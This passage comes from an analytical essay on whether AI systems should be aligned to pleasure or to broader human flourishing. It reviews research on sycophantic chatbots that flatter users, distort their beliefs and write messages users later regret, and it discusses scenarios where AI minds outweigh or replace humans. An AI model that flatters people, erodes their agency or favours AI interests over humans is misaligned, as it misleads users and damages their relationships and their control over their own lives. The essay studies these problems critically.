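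The effect in people's own conflicts was modest. Average willingness to repair fell from about 4.9 to 4.4, still above the middle of the scale. The experiments also had no neutral version of the AI, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and a woman whose friend had treated her badly might be right to feel less inclined to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm here because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants were only imagining what they would do.

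The ratings are easier to interpret. In both experiments, people preferred the AI that left them less willing to reconcile, and they rated it as more trustworthy.

### Letting a chatbot decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied agency in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

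They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what she did next. Asking for help does not count by itself, and neither does losing a skill, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

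In one common pattern, people asked the AI for complete messages to send to someone they were dating. It supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Neither Ines nor Tom was to blame when a program secretly answered their letters, but here one of the two people dating has asked the AI to write the messages, and the other may believe they are sincere.

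Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

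The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message do not go back and tell the chatbot.

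Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average among conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment, and among those in which people had actually come to believe something false. The share was well below average where people had acted or made value judgements against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of these cases by the person's regret.

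User ratings used in training can reflect harms that users have noticed, but they are much less likely to reflect damage to users' judgement, because users rely on that same judgement to give the ratings.

The evidence has weaknesses. People who rate conversations may be unlike other users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings and report that over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe". The researchers also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

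They then tested whether a preference model would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the preference model. So this preference model did not amplify users' taste for such answers, as the flattery example might suggest it would, but it did not correct for that taste either.

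### Approval and pleasure

These results are at most weak evidence against hedonism. They show that people approved of what was bad for their agency and relationships, but approval is at best a proxy for pleasure. People can approve of an answer because it was useful, even if it upset them, and a thumbs up doesn't measure how they feel a month later or how anyone else feels.

A hedonistic utilitarian would therefore object to most of this flattery too. Suppose it gives a man 2 units of pleasure one evening, and because of it he does not apologise to his brother. If the quarrel then reduces each brother's pleasure by half a unit a week for a year, the flattery has caused a net loss of 50 units. The two studies are evidence against using immediate approval as a training signal, and a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to reject that signal.

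A test of hedonism itself would need a case in which flattery gave everyone more pleasure in the long run but left them with fewer real friendships or less control over their lives. People would then have to judge whether something had gone wrong, as they do with Nozick's example of a man whose friends only pretend to admire his art, because ratings from chatbot users could not settle the question.

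### Preferences as evidence

A developer might collect better preferences, for example by asking people again after a month. This would probably help, since some people who sent the AI's messages would have changed their minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, and they reject preferences as the alignment target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on their argument, which includes three objections to treating preferences as the source of value.

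One objection to training on preferences is that they leave out most of what people mean by their values. Words such as "loyal" and "cruel" describe an action and evaluate it at once. If someone prefers answer A to answer B, the data record only that she ranked A higher, not whether she found it kind or merely flattering. A system trained on the ranking can't determine from it which quality she preferred, and flattery is often easier to produce than kindness.

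A second complaint is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father. If she valued the two equally, an extra £100 a year from the job should settle the matter, but it almost certainly would not. A preference model must give each option a single number, so it will rank the two even though she does not.

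The third is that we cannot tell from people's preferences alone which ones are acceptable. A man may sincerely want help humiliating his neighbour, and if preferences were all that mattered, helping him would count as a success.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, though other evidence can outweigh it. They want an AI system to meet the standards of its role, as negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a good adviser asks a client who has quarrelled with someone how the other person sees it, even if the client would enjoy the conversation more without the question. This approach fits the results on flattery well. Its drawback is that other people help set the standards of a good adviser, whereas a person's preferences are their own.

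### From avoiding harm to supporting flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. The support should suit the context, allow for different values and let users direct their own lives. It should also be "polycentric", with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one.

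They contrast this with "negative alignment", which aims to prevent harm. They credit negative alignment with successes, such as models that refuse over 97 per cent of dangerous requests, up from almost none in early models. But a model can pass every safety test and still be mediocre or sycophantic. Safety rules also contain value judgements that developers seldom state. For example, a model will refuse to help build a bomb but may help make a factory farm more efficient, although many people have serious ethical concerns about factory farming. As systems act in more varied situations, developers also cannot list every harm in advance.

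The paper compares the change to one in psychology. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists focused on diagnosing and treating disorders, and they could not learn what a good life was from measures of depression. Later researchers studied well-being directly, and some found that exercises designed to improve it also reduced psychiatric symptoms. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training a model towards good behaviour will likewise make it less sycophantic, without a separate fix for each fault. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence comes from people, and a language model may not respond to training as a patient responds to therapy.

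Some researchers decline to choose between hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism, because they think the goods described by these theories support one another. Developing patience might help a woman finish a novel she has long wanted to write, and finishing it might make her happy. In a case like this, a developer does not need to know whether the patience, the finished novel or the happiness is good in itself.

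The difficulty comes when the theories disagree. Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every evening. He is happier than he was, but he sees his friends less and less. If his happiness will last, a hedonist may see nothing wrong for him. A desire theorist will ask what he wants from the rest of his life. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good will think he is losing something important even if he does not miss it. The companion has to either encourage him to see his friends or not. Positive alignment leaves such choices to users, so in practice it will often follow a desire theory, at least when the user knows what he wants.

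The paper is also unclear about whether flourishing is something to maximise. Its abstract mentions "maximizing human flourishing", but its introduction warns against systems that treat well-being as an objective function to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. The warning fits the rest of the proposal better and is consistent with Grietzer's view that flourishing is partly a way of acting.

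The suggested methods cover the whole development of a model:

- Before training, developers would write tests for what they want, such as sound moral reasoning and even-handedness on politics.
- When choosing training text, they would add good examples as well as removing bad ones. They might include more considerate conversations and more ethical writing from different cultures, and generate examples where the internet has too few.
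- When collecting feedback, they could ask people to write down why one answer is better than another, so that others can inspect and dispute the reasons. Members of the public could help write the principles on which the model is trained.
- Once people are using the system, it could remember their long-term goals and help with those as well as with today's request.

These are mostly proposals, and several leave the hardest judgement to whoever carries them out. For example, the paper calls for filters to distinguish politeness from "genuine moral depth". Somebody would have to decide which texts have moral depth, and a model trained on those texts might learn to sound wise without giving better advice. Recording people's reasons seems more promising, because it addresses the complaint that a ranking doesn't distinguish kindness from flattery.

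### A benchmark for flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues mention the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test that Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other faith organisations, directed the research and employs many of the authors.

The benchmark has seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. The developers added faith, citing both its importance to many people and research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

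The benchmark has 1,229 questions. According to the published breakdown, about 69 per cent have a correct answer, such as which hormone may link obesity to womb cancer, or what Kant thought morality requires. The rest ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models acting as experts judge the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it. If advice about retirement savings mentions talking to family, the relationships judge can score it too.

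Each dimension therefore has three scores out of 100: one for correct answers, one for advice on that subject, and one for relevant advice on other subjects. The dimension's score is their geometric mean, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of the faith dimension, so its faith score was (74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) = 43. Its overall score was 72, and would have been 78 without the faith dimension. The 72 was the highest score of the 28 models tested, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 68 and Grok 3 at 67. No model reached 90, the benchmark developers' threshold for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

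Hilliard and colleagues use geometric means to keep strength in one dimension from making up for weakness in another. A geometric mean penalizes imbalance more than an ordinary average does, but it rules out compensation only when a score is zero. With two dimensions, for example, scores of 50 and 98 give a geometric mean of 70, the same as scores of 70 and 70. To reflect Nussbaum's claim that no amount of comfort makes up for losing one's religious freedom, a measure would need a minimum score for each dimension.

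A more basic question is whether the benchmark measures support for flourishing or skill in talking about it. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge that a good adviser needs, but a bad adviser may have it too. In the judges' questions, 12 of the roughly 30 points depend on whether the advice refers to the principles of the relevant dimension and agrees with them. Advice earns 1 point if it would strengthen the user's relationships and can earn another for encouraging her to contact someone else or a professional. It can also earn a quarter of a point for being persuasive, though persuasive advice can be bad. The arithmetic also seems to need checking, because the published weights add up to 30.25 points but the formula converts scores to percentages by dividing by 32.5, so perfect advice would score only 93%.

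The results give reason to doubt the judges' scores. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23 per cent of the health questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88, compared with 92 for o3, which had answered 78 per cent correctly. Unless the advice questions were much easier, the judges were probably responding largely to how the advice sounded. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, scored only 53 on the test itself.

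Flattery would also be hard to detect this way, because the benchmark consists of single questions and the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found usually grew over many exchanges. Nobody follows the advice, so the benchmark cannot show whether it would help. The developers say that finding out would require tracking people over time, because flourishing is gradual.

### Asking people about their lives

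The Global Flourishing Study, a $43.4 million project, repeatedly surveys about 200,000 people in 22 countries about how their lives are going, though it isn't a study of AI. According to Hilliard and colleagues, participants report how happy and healthy they are, whether what they do seems worthwhile, and whether they are content with their friendships. They also answer questions about character, such as whether they can give up some happiness now for more later, and about whether they worry about paying for food and housing. In early results, average happiness and life satisfaction are highest among groups such as older people, married people and those who attend religious services more than once a week.

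Such findings don't show that attending services makes people happy, since happy people may be more likely to go. But developers could use the same questions in an experiment. They could randomly give people one of two assistants, one trained on immediate approval and the other trained to support their long-term aims, and question both groups a year later. They could also ask participants' friends about the relationships, because people may not notice that they have become worse company.

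Smaller experiments suggest that the effects will be hard to find. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. Even a good result, like Deci and Ryan's findings on autonomy and relatedness, would not help resolve the dispute with hedonism.

### What two companies ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should care about people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and should avoid flattery. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide the code. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give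 that support while helping them find other sources of it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The spec also instructs the assistant not to be sycophantic or steer users towards an agenda of its own.

Neither document tells a model to maximise pleasure. Both treat dependence on AI as a possible harm even when the user enjoys it, which fits an account of flourishing that includes agency and relationships. A hedonist could still agree with this, since lonely and dependent people tend to end up unhappy.

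The test of what a person would endorse on reflection resembles the desire theory that counts only informed desires. It works well for the woman who wants code, but it is less reliable when conversations with the AI have changed how someone reflects. Most of the people who adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study still believed them afterward, so many would presumably have said, if asked, that they endorsed their reliance on the AI.

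### Paternalism

An AI system that tries to support someone's flourishing may override her own view of what is good for her. If it kept sending her to see her friends when she didn't want to go, it would be paternalistic, just as a hedonistic system would be if it kept her content against her will.

Laukkonen and colleagues take this objection seriously and reply that users should choose their own aims. A person could ask for a system that simply follows instructions, or for one that holds her to her long-term goals. They compare the second with hiring a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement a client wants but whose advice she can refuse. They call this "consented guidance", as opposed to imposing experts' values.

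Suppose that in January a woman asks her assistant to discourage her from sending angry messages to her sister. In March she is furious and tells it to write one. If it refuses, it is enforcing a decision that she may have good reason to change. If it writes the message at once, her request in January achieved nothing. It seems best for the assistant to remind her what she asked for and why, and then do as she says. This leaves the decision with her and gives her a reason of her own to reconsider.

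Many supposed cases of paternalism are easier than this. An assistant that tells a man he was unfair to his brother doesn't take any decision away from him, because he can ignore what it says. Secretly rewriting his angry email to sound friendly would be paternalistic. So training systems not to flatter people need not override anyone's choices.

User choice works less well when people do not understand what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Given a choice between the two for everyday use, many would pick the flattering one, believing it to be impartial. The researchers suggest that people might change their minds once they could recognize the flattery. Developers could test this by showing users a candid answer next to the flattering one.

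Developers also have to set the system's default behaviour, and many people never change the settings. Developers therefore inevitably have some influence on how people live, though a default that users can easily change is much less objectionable than a rule. Children need more protection because they are less able to give informed consent. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Cinoo Lee, a researcher on the flattery study, told reporters that its implications could be even more serious for children because they are still learning to cope with conflict and to recognise when they are wrong.

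The hardest case is an adult who understands the alternatives and still wants an AI to soothe her or run her life. Sharma and colleagues found people who called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. They don't assume that this is harmful, since some adults choose such relationships with other people. Someone who values agency has a reason to let her decide, because overriding her choice would undermine her agency. But they also have a reason to worry, because each decision she hands over leaves her with less practice at making later ones, including the decision to stop relying on the AI.

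## Choosing a target when people disagree about the good

Users who dislike an AI assistant's idea of flourishing can complain or stop using it, and its developers can retrain it. A very capable system that had already filled much of the universe with the wrong kind of mind would be much harder to correct. Hedonists and their critics would both lose a great deal from such a mistake. Neither side is likely to convince the other soon, so anyone choosing an alignment target has to decide what to do while people still disagree.

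### How much one omission could cost

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future could lose nearly all its value if AI systems left out one part of what humans care about. He imagines minds that share almost every human value. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single optimised experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as though it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

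Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply that any intelligent system would keep something like boredom, because trying new things is a good way to learn. He agrees that a system has reason to explore, but only up to a point. Someone who cared only about good food might try 500 restaurants and then eat at the best one every night for the rest of her life. He thinks people want novelty for its own sake because of how they evolved, and that most possible minds would not. This seems right for a system with nothing left to learn. A system with rivals or unsolved problems would go on exploring, but only while it had them.

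A hedonist would judge these futures differently. If the endlessly repeated experience were pleasant enough, she would count it as a success, since it is close to hedonium. Of the three futures, only the one without experience must be worthless to her. Yudkowsky's cases therefore show how completely two people can disagree about the value of the same future, but they don't refute hedonism.

One of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 units of resources produced 5,000 units of pleasure as loops and 600 as people living in a community. Building communities would therefore achieve 12 per cent of the possible value if hedonism is true, while building loops would achieve nothing if a good life requires agency and company. This is a reason to prefer communities, but it depends on the figures. If loops were a million times as efficient as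 communities at producing pleasure, a hedonist would regard a universe of communities as almost entirely wasted.

### A narrow target

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it could have achieved. He and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on the essays discussed here, measure a future's value on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

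MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that on most plausible moral views this future would score far below 1, though most people would probably expect it to score close to 1.

One of their reasons is the dispute between pleasure and flourishing. Theories of well-being currently have similar practical implications, because money, health and education help people on all of them. A civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between the theories. It might build "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never develop, which would lose almost everything of value if an objective list theory is true. Or it might fill the universe with friendship and learning,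 which would waste resources that could have supported far more pleasure if only pleasure matters.

They also suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the total value low. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. For five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected average is 0.5 and the expected product is about 0.03.

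The model is useful as a warning, but both of its assumptions are doubtful. The factors are unlikely to be independent, since free people also tend to be happier. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be about 0.17. Multiplying the scores also makes a life worthless if it lacks any one of the goods, which few critics of hedonism would say even of a contented hermit.

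### When more resources stop mattering

Whether the target is narrow also depends on how value grows with resources. For a total utilitarian it grows roughly in proportion, so twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much value. On other views value levels off, and a second galaxy of happy people adds much less than the first. Let r be the number of stars with flourishing societies around them. A simple formula for value that levels off is r/(r + 1), which gives these scores:

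| Where flourishing societies live | Value grows in proportion | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Around one star | 1 in 10²² | 0.5 |
| Around nine stars | 9 in 10²² | 0.9 |
| Throughout the Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | Almost 1 |
| Around all 10²² stars within reach | 1 | Almost 1 |

In the first column, a future can be mostly great only if people or their successors use more than half of the resources within reach, and use them in nearly the best way. The second condition is there because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a few uses of resources to be far more valuable than the rest. This makes the target narrow even for hedonists. Two hedonists who agree completely about theory could still disagree about which experience produces the most pleasure per unit of resources, and each would then think that the other's preferred universe wasted most of its resources.

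MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most views of the kind in the second column are demanding too, although they look much more forgiving. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain many alien civilisations, humanity adds only a tiny amount to an enormous total. A small enough section of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice value would again grow in proportion to resources.

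If the limit instead applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how one counts suffering. If good and bad things each have their own limit, one star's worth of misery among 10²² stars subtracts 0.5 from the universe's value, so even a nearly perfect universe is not mostly great. If one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the target becomes much wider, but the results can be odd. A million galaxies of misery that exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness would be worth 0, the same as extinction, and adding nine happy stars would raise this to 0.9.

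The argument assumes that the value of every future can be expressed as a single number. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some reasonable views don't allow this, but mostly leave them aside. Grietzer's view of flourishing is one such view. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is therefore most worrying for people who want to maximise something, even if that something is flourishing.

### Super-beneficiaries

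Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. The Alignment Forum's entry on *super beneficiaries* defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Critics of utilitarianism had long called such a being a "utility monster" and argued that the theory would require everyone else to give up everything for it. One reason to expect digital super-beneficiaries is that computer hardware runs millions of times faster than neurons.

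*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two cases. In the first, one digital mind might benefit more from a given amount of resources than any human could. In the second, each digital mind might benefit no more than a human, but digital minds would outweigh humans because there are so many of them. The distinction matters because a remedy for the first case may not work for the second. Giving every mind an equal share would stop one super-beneficiary from taking everything, but if there were 10 trillion digital minds and 10 billion humans, it would leave humans with about 0.1 per cent.

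A richer theory of well-being removes neither this problem nor the general replacement worry. If ten AI systems could have friendships as deep as those of ten humans on a thousandth of the resources, maximizing total flourishing would favour the AI systems. A critic might deny that AI systems could be real friends, but the case for agency and community doesn't limit these goods to biological minds.

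She could instead argue that it is wrong to kill or dispossess people even to produce a better world. This would rule out replacing humans by force. It would not rule out AI systems gradually outnumbering humans, without harming anyone, because they took fewer resources to create.

### Reserving a share for humans

*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay AI Frontiers published in September 2026, attacks Shulman and Bostrom's paper. It reports that they describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent.

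Like Pearce's proposal to spare the region where people live, such a division would sacrifice very little by a total utilitarian's standards. Humans might also do well by present standards. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* mentions that digital minds could bring massive economic growth, and in an economy a million times larger than today's, a 0.01 per cent share would be a hundred times everything people now have.

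AI Frontiers compares this to letting humans live in a terrarium, and argues that the compromise shows what utilitarians would do if they had to choose. That criticism seems fair to the theory. Suppose one policy guarantees human survival but limits AI systems to 1 per cent of the well-being they could have. A second policy removes the limit but carries a 20 per cent risk that humans die out while AI systems flourish. If humans can contribute only 0.01 per cent of the possible total, the first policy achieves about 1 per cent of it and the second more than 99.99 per cent, so the risk to humans hardly affects the calculation.

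### The charge against people at AI companies

The essay also claims that many influential people at AI companies hold such views, but its evidence for this is weaker. It cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, without explaining how he arrived at them. Critch thinks about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us. He thinks another 5 per cent or so accept extinction because they believe AI will be fitter to survive. People in the first group may not be utilitarians, since they could consider AI systems morally superior because they expect them to be more honest or less cruel.

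AI Frontiers also lists personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. These ties suggest that the leaders know utilitarian ideas well, but don't show that they would risk human extinction for those ideas. The essay concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recommends the essay, which he attributes to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Another replies that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". She adds that utilitarians may want humans to survive and stay in control because they doubt that AI systems can have well-being, or fear that it would be negative. A third points out that a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals rather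 than optimise for anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted happy AI successors would have to solve the alignment problem first.

These are good reasons to think that most utilitarians would oppose replacing humans today, but they depend on uncertainty about AI systems. They would no longer apply to someone who became confident that a system was blissful and well aligned. The forum's other main reply defends the theory itself, with a commenter complaining that the essay rejects impartiality because people dislike its conclusion, and saying that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison shows that an unpopular conclusion can be right, but not that impartiality is right in this case, because someone can believe that slaves' interests count as much as their owners' and still reject adding up welfare in the way that favours replacement.

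AI Frontiers argues that the US government should treat utilitarian influence at AI companies as an insider threat, and block that influence once AI can do more of the development work. It would be better to prevent any small group from releasing a system that could take control. This would protect people from utilitarians as well as careless or power-hungry developers, without requiring investigations of employees' moral beliefs.

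### Eigenism

The alternative that the essay recommends comes from Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. An eigenist evaluates an outcome by

S = Σᵢ c(i) · w(i)

where w(i) is the well-being of being i and c(i), between 0 and 1, is how closely that being is connected to the person or AI system making the evaluation. A utilitarian sets c at 1 for everyone, and an egoist sets it at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies in between. He leaves open what well-being consists in, so a hedonist could be an eigenist.

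He measures connection by how much of a person's identity, such as memories, roles and traits, another being carries. When several beings carry the same piece of information, they divide the credit for it, which prevents large numbers of AI systems from outweighing a few people.

Suppose a woman's identity consists of ten equal pieces. Nine are found only in her and the people close to her, and almost every mind has the tenth. If a trillion AI systems share the tenth piece, together they get at most a tenth of her concern, however many there are. If her family's well-being averages 10 and the AI systems' averages 100, the total is about 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If the family disappears and nothing else changes, the total falls to 10. But if the family's resources could raise the AI systems' average from 100 to more than 190, replacing the family would increase the total. On these figures,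 Eigenism keeps AI systems from outweighing people by number alone, but they can still outweigh people if they are happy enough.

In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein responds to the Eigenism paper, not the later essay. He argues that similarity has no moral importance in itself. He says it would be absurd for him to care more about one of two otherwise identical people because she shares his favourite colour. He also objects that the theory would require a parent who happened to be more like a stranger's child than her own to save the stranger's child from a fire instead of her own. Hendrycks says connection need not mean shared identity, so he could count the parent-child relationship directly. But he would then have to explain which relationships count and how much, which his measure of shared information was supposed to determine.

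Adelstein's objection about copies is especially serious for digital minds, which are easy to copy. Hendrycks compares identical copies of an AI system to copies of *Hamlet*: shredding 999 out of 1,000 leaves the play intact. But if identical copies share the moral concern owed to one mind, then torturing a thousand of them is no worse than torturing one. A theory for a world of AI systems should not have this result.

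Adelstein also cites rough figures from the paper's appendix, under which a person would matter about 360 billion times as much to herself as a foreign stranger does. He says one enjoyable meal of his own would then matter more than feeding everyone in India. A forum commenter reads the same figures as giving a family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative, but even a much smaller ratio would be hard to accept.

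Eigenism also raises the question of whose connections an AI system should use. If it used its own, it might favour other AI systems over humans. Hendrycks cites research in which models show more affinity for systems that share their traits, but he hopes that long shared histories with people will make human flourishing part of a system's own interest. If the system used a person's connections instead, developers would have to choose which person.

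### Mixing pleasure with preferences

Another approach does not require choosing between what people want and what they enjoy. Its proposer imagines an AI system that maximises

U = qUₚ + (1 − q)Uₕ

where Uₚ measures how far people's preferences are met, Uₕ measures their pleasure, and q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0, people are happy but their wishes count for nothing. If q is 1, the system might satisfy all their preferences and leave them miserable. The proposer thinks that any value between about 0.05 and 0.95 would give an acceptable future, although the futures might be very different from one another.

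This works if the system can satisfy both aims fairly well at once. Suppose it has three options, with invented scores:

| Outcome | Uₚ | Uₕ | U at q = 0.05 | U at q = 0.5 | U at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bliss, wishes ignored | 0 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Every wish met, mild misery | 100 | −10 | −4.5 | 45 | 94.5 |
| Both mostly satisfied | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The balanced outcome wins when q is between 0.1 and about 0.91. At 0.05 and 0.95 an extreme outcome wins, so even with these favourable scores the safe range is a little narrower than the proposer suggests.

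If pleasure and preferences conflict more sharply, the best balanced outcome might score only (50, 50), while the extremes score (0, 100) and (100, 0). The balanced outcome is then worth 50 for every q, and the extremes are worth 100(1 − q) and 100q. One of the extremes is worth more than 50 unless q is exactly 0.5, when all three outcomes tie. Setting q near 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee a compromise. The system chooses the balanced outcome only if it is better than the corresponding average of the extremes.

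A system could instead score each outcome by whichever of the two numbers is lower. The balanced outcome would get 50 and both extremes would get 0. The proposer considers a smoothed version of this rule. But under the simple version, (51, 51) beats (50, 1,000), which seems wrong if the extra pleasure matters at all.

The choice of scale also affects how much pleasure counts. Doubling every number for pleasure doubles its weight, even though the experiences are the same. One commenter adds that people can suffer more severely than they can enjoy themselves. If pleasure runs from −990 to +10 and developers compress that range to 100 points, moving someone from +2 to −2 lowers the score by only 0.4 points. The system might then accept constant mild unhappiness in exchange for small gains in preference satisfaction.

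In this proposal, Uₕ is the pleasure of the people concerned, but a hedonistic utilitarian would want it to include the pleasure of every mind the system could create. Hedonium might then score (0, 1,000,000), and the (90, 90) outcome would beat it only if q were above 0.9999. The formula protects people only if the pleasure term is capped or excludes new minds, and a convinced hedonist would reject both restrictions.

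Another commenter, objecting from the opposite side, argues that if preferences are what really matter, and lowering q from 1 to 0.05 halves how well the system satisfies them, the loss is as bad as a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. The proposer answers that human preferences are too vague and contradictory for any value of q to be the true one. A critic who values agency and friendship could object that neither term in the mixture measures them directly. A person who enjoyed letting a chatbot run her life and wanted it to continue could score highly on both terms.

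### Dividing resources among views

People with different values could also each control part of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that one group wants a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest total well-being. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. The utilitarians would give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies, and the others would have all the space they wanted.

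A hedonist could accept this for the sake of peace, as in Pearce's compromise, and so could a critic who mainly wants human communities to continue. But it works because the two groups want very different amounts. If the critic also thinks that a universe with twice as many flourishing communities is twice as good, each side wants everything, and an equal division gives each half of what it wants.

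MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such groups might agree on a "hybrid good", for example a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If this achieved 80 per cent of the possible value on each view, both groups would prefer it to splitting the resources equally. They doubt that a hybrid could often achieve this much when both views have very specific ideals. In the earlier example, communities produced only 12 per cent as much pleasure as loops, so a hedonist would do better to take half the resources and use them all for loops.

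Dividing resources also leaves room for extortion, like the threat to make dolorium. Someone who cares about animals could lose resources to someone who threatens to mistreat animals, so the problem affects many critics of hedonism as well as hedonists.

Critics may also refuse to divide the galaxies with hedonists because the minds created in the hedonists' share would not have agreed to live there. A critic who thinks happiness machines are just a waste can let others build them. But if she thinks it is wrong to create minds that are content to have no control over their lives, like the contented slaves in the objection to hedonism, she will still object even if she gets a galaxy of her own.

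### Acting on moral uncertainty

A decision-maker could weigh moral theories by how likely she thinks each is to be true, instead of dividing the universe among people. She scores each option under every theory and chooses the option with the highest expected score. This resembles calculating expected value in an ordinary gamble, except that she is uncertain about which theory is right rather than about what will happen.

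Suppose she assigns a probability of 50 per cent each to hedonism and a flourishing theory. On the earlier figures, loops score 100 under hedonism and 0 under the flourishing theory, while communities score 12 under hedonism and 100 under the flourishing theory. Communities then have the higher expected score, 56 against 50. But if she raises the probability of hedonism to 54 per cent, loops have the higher expected score, 54 against about 52.5.

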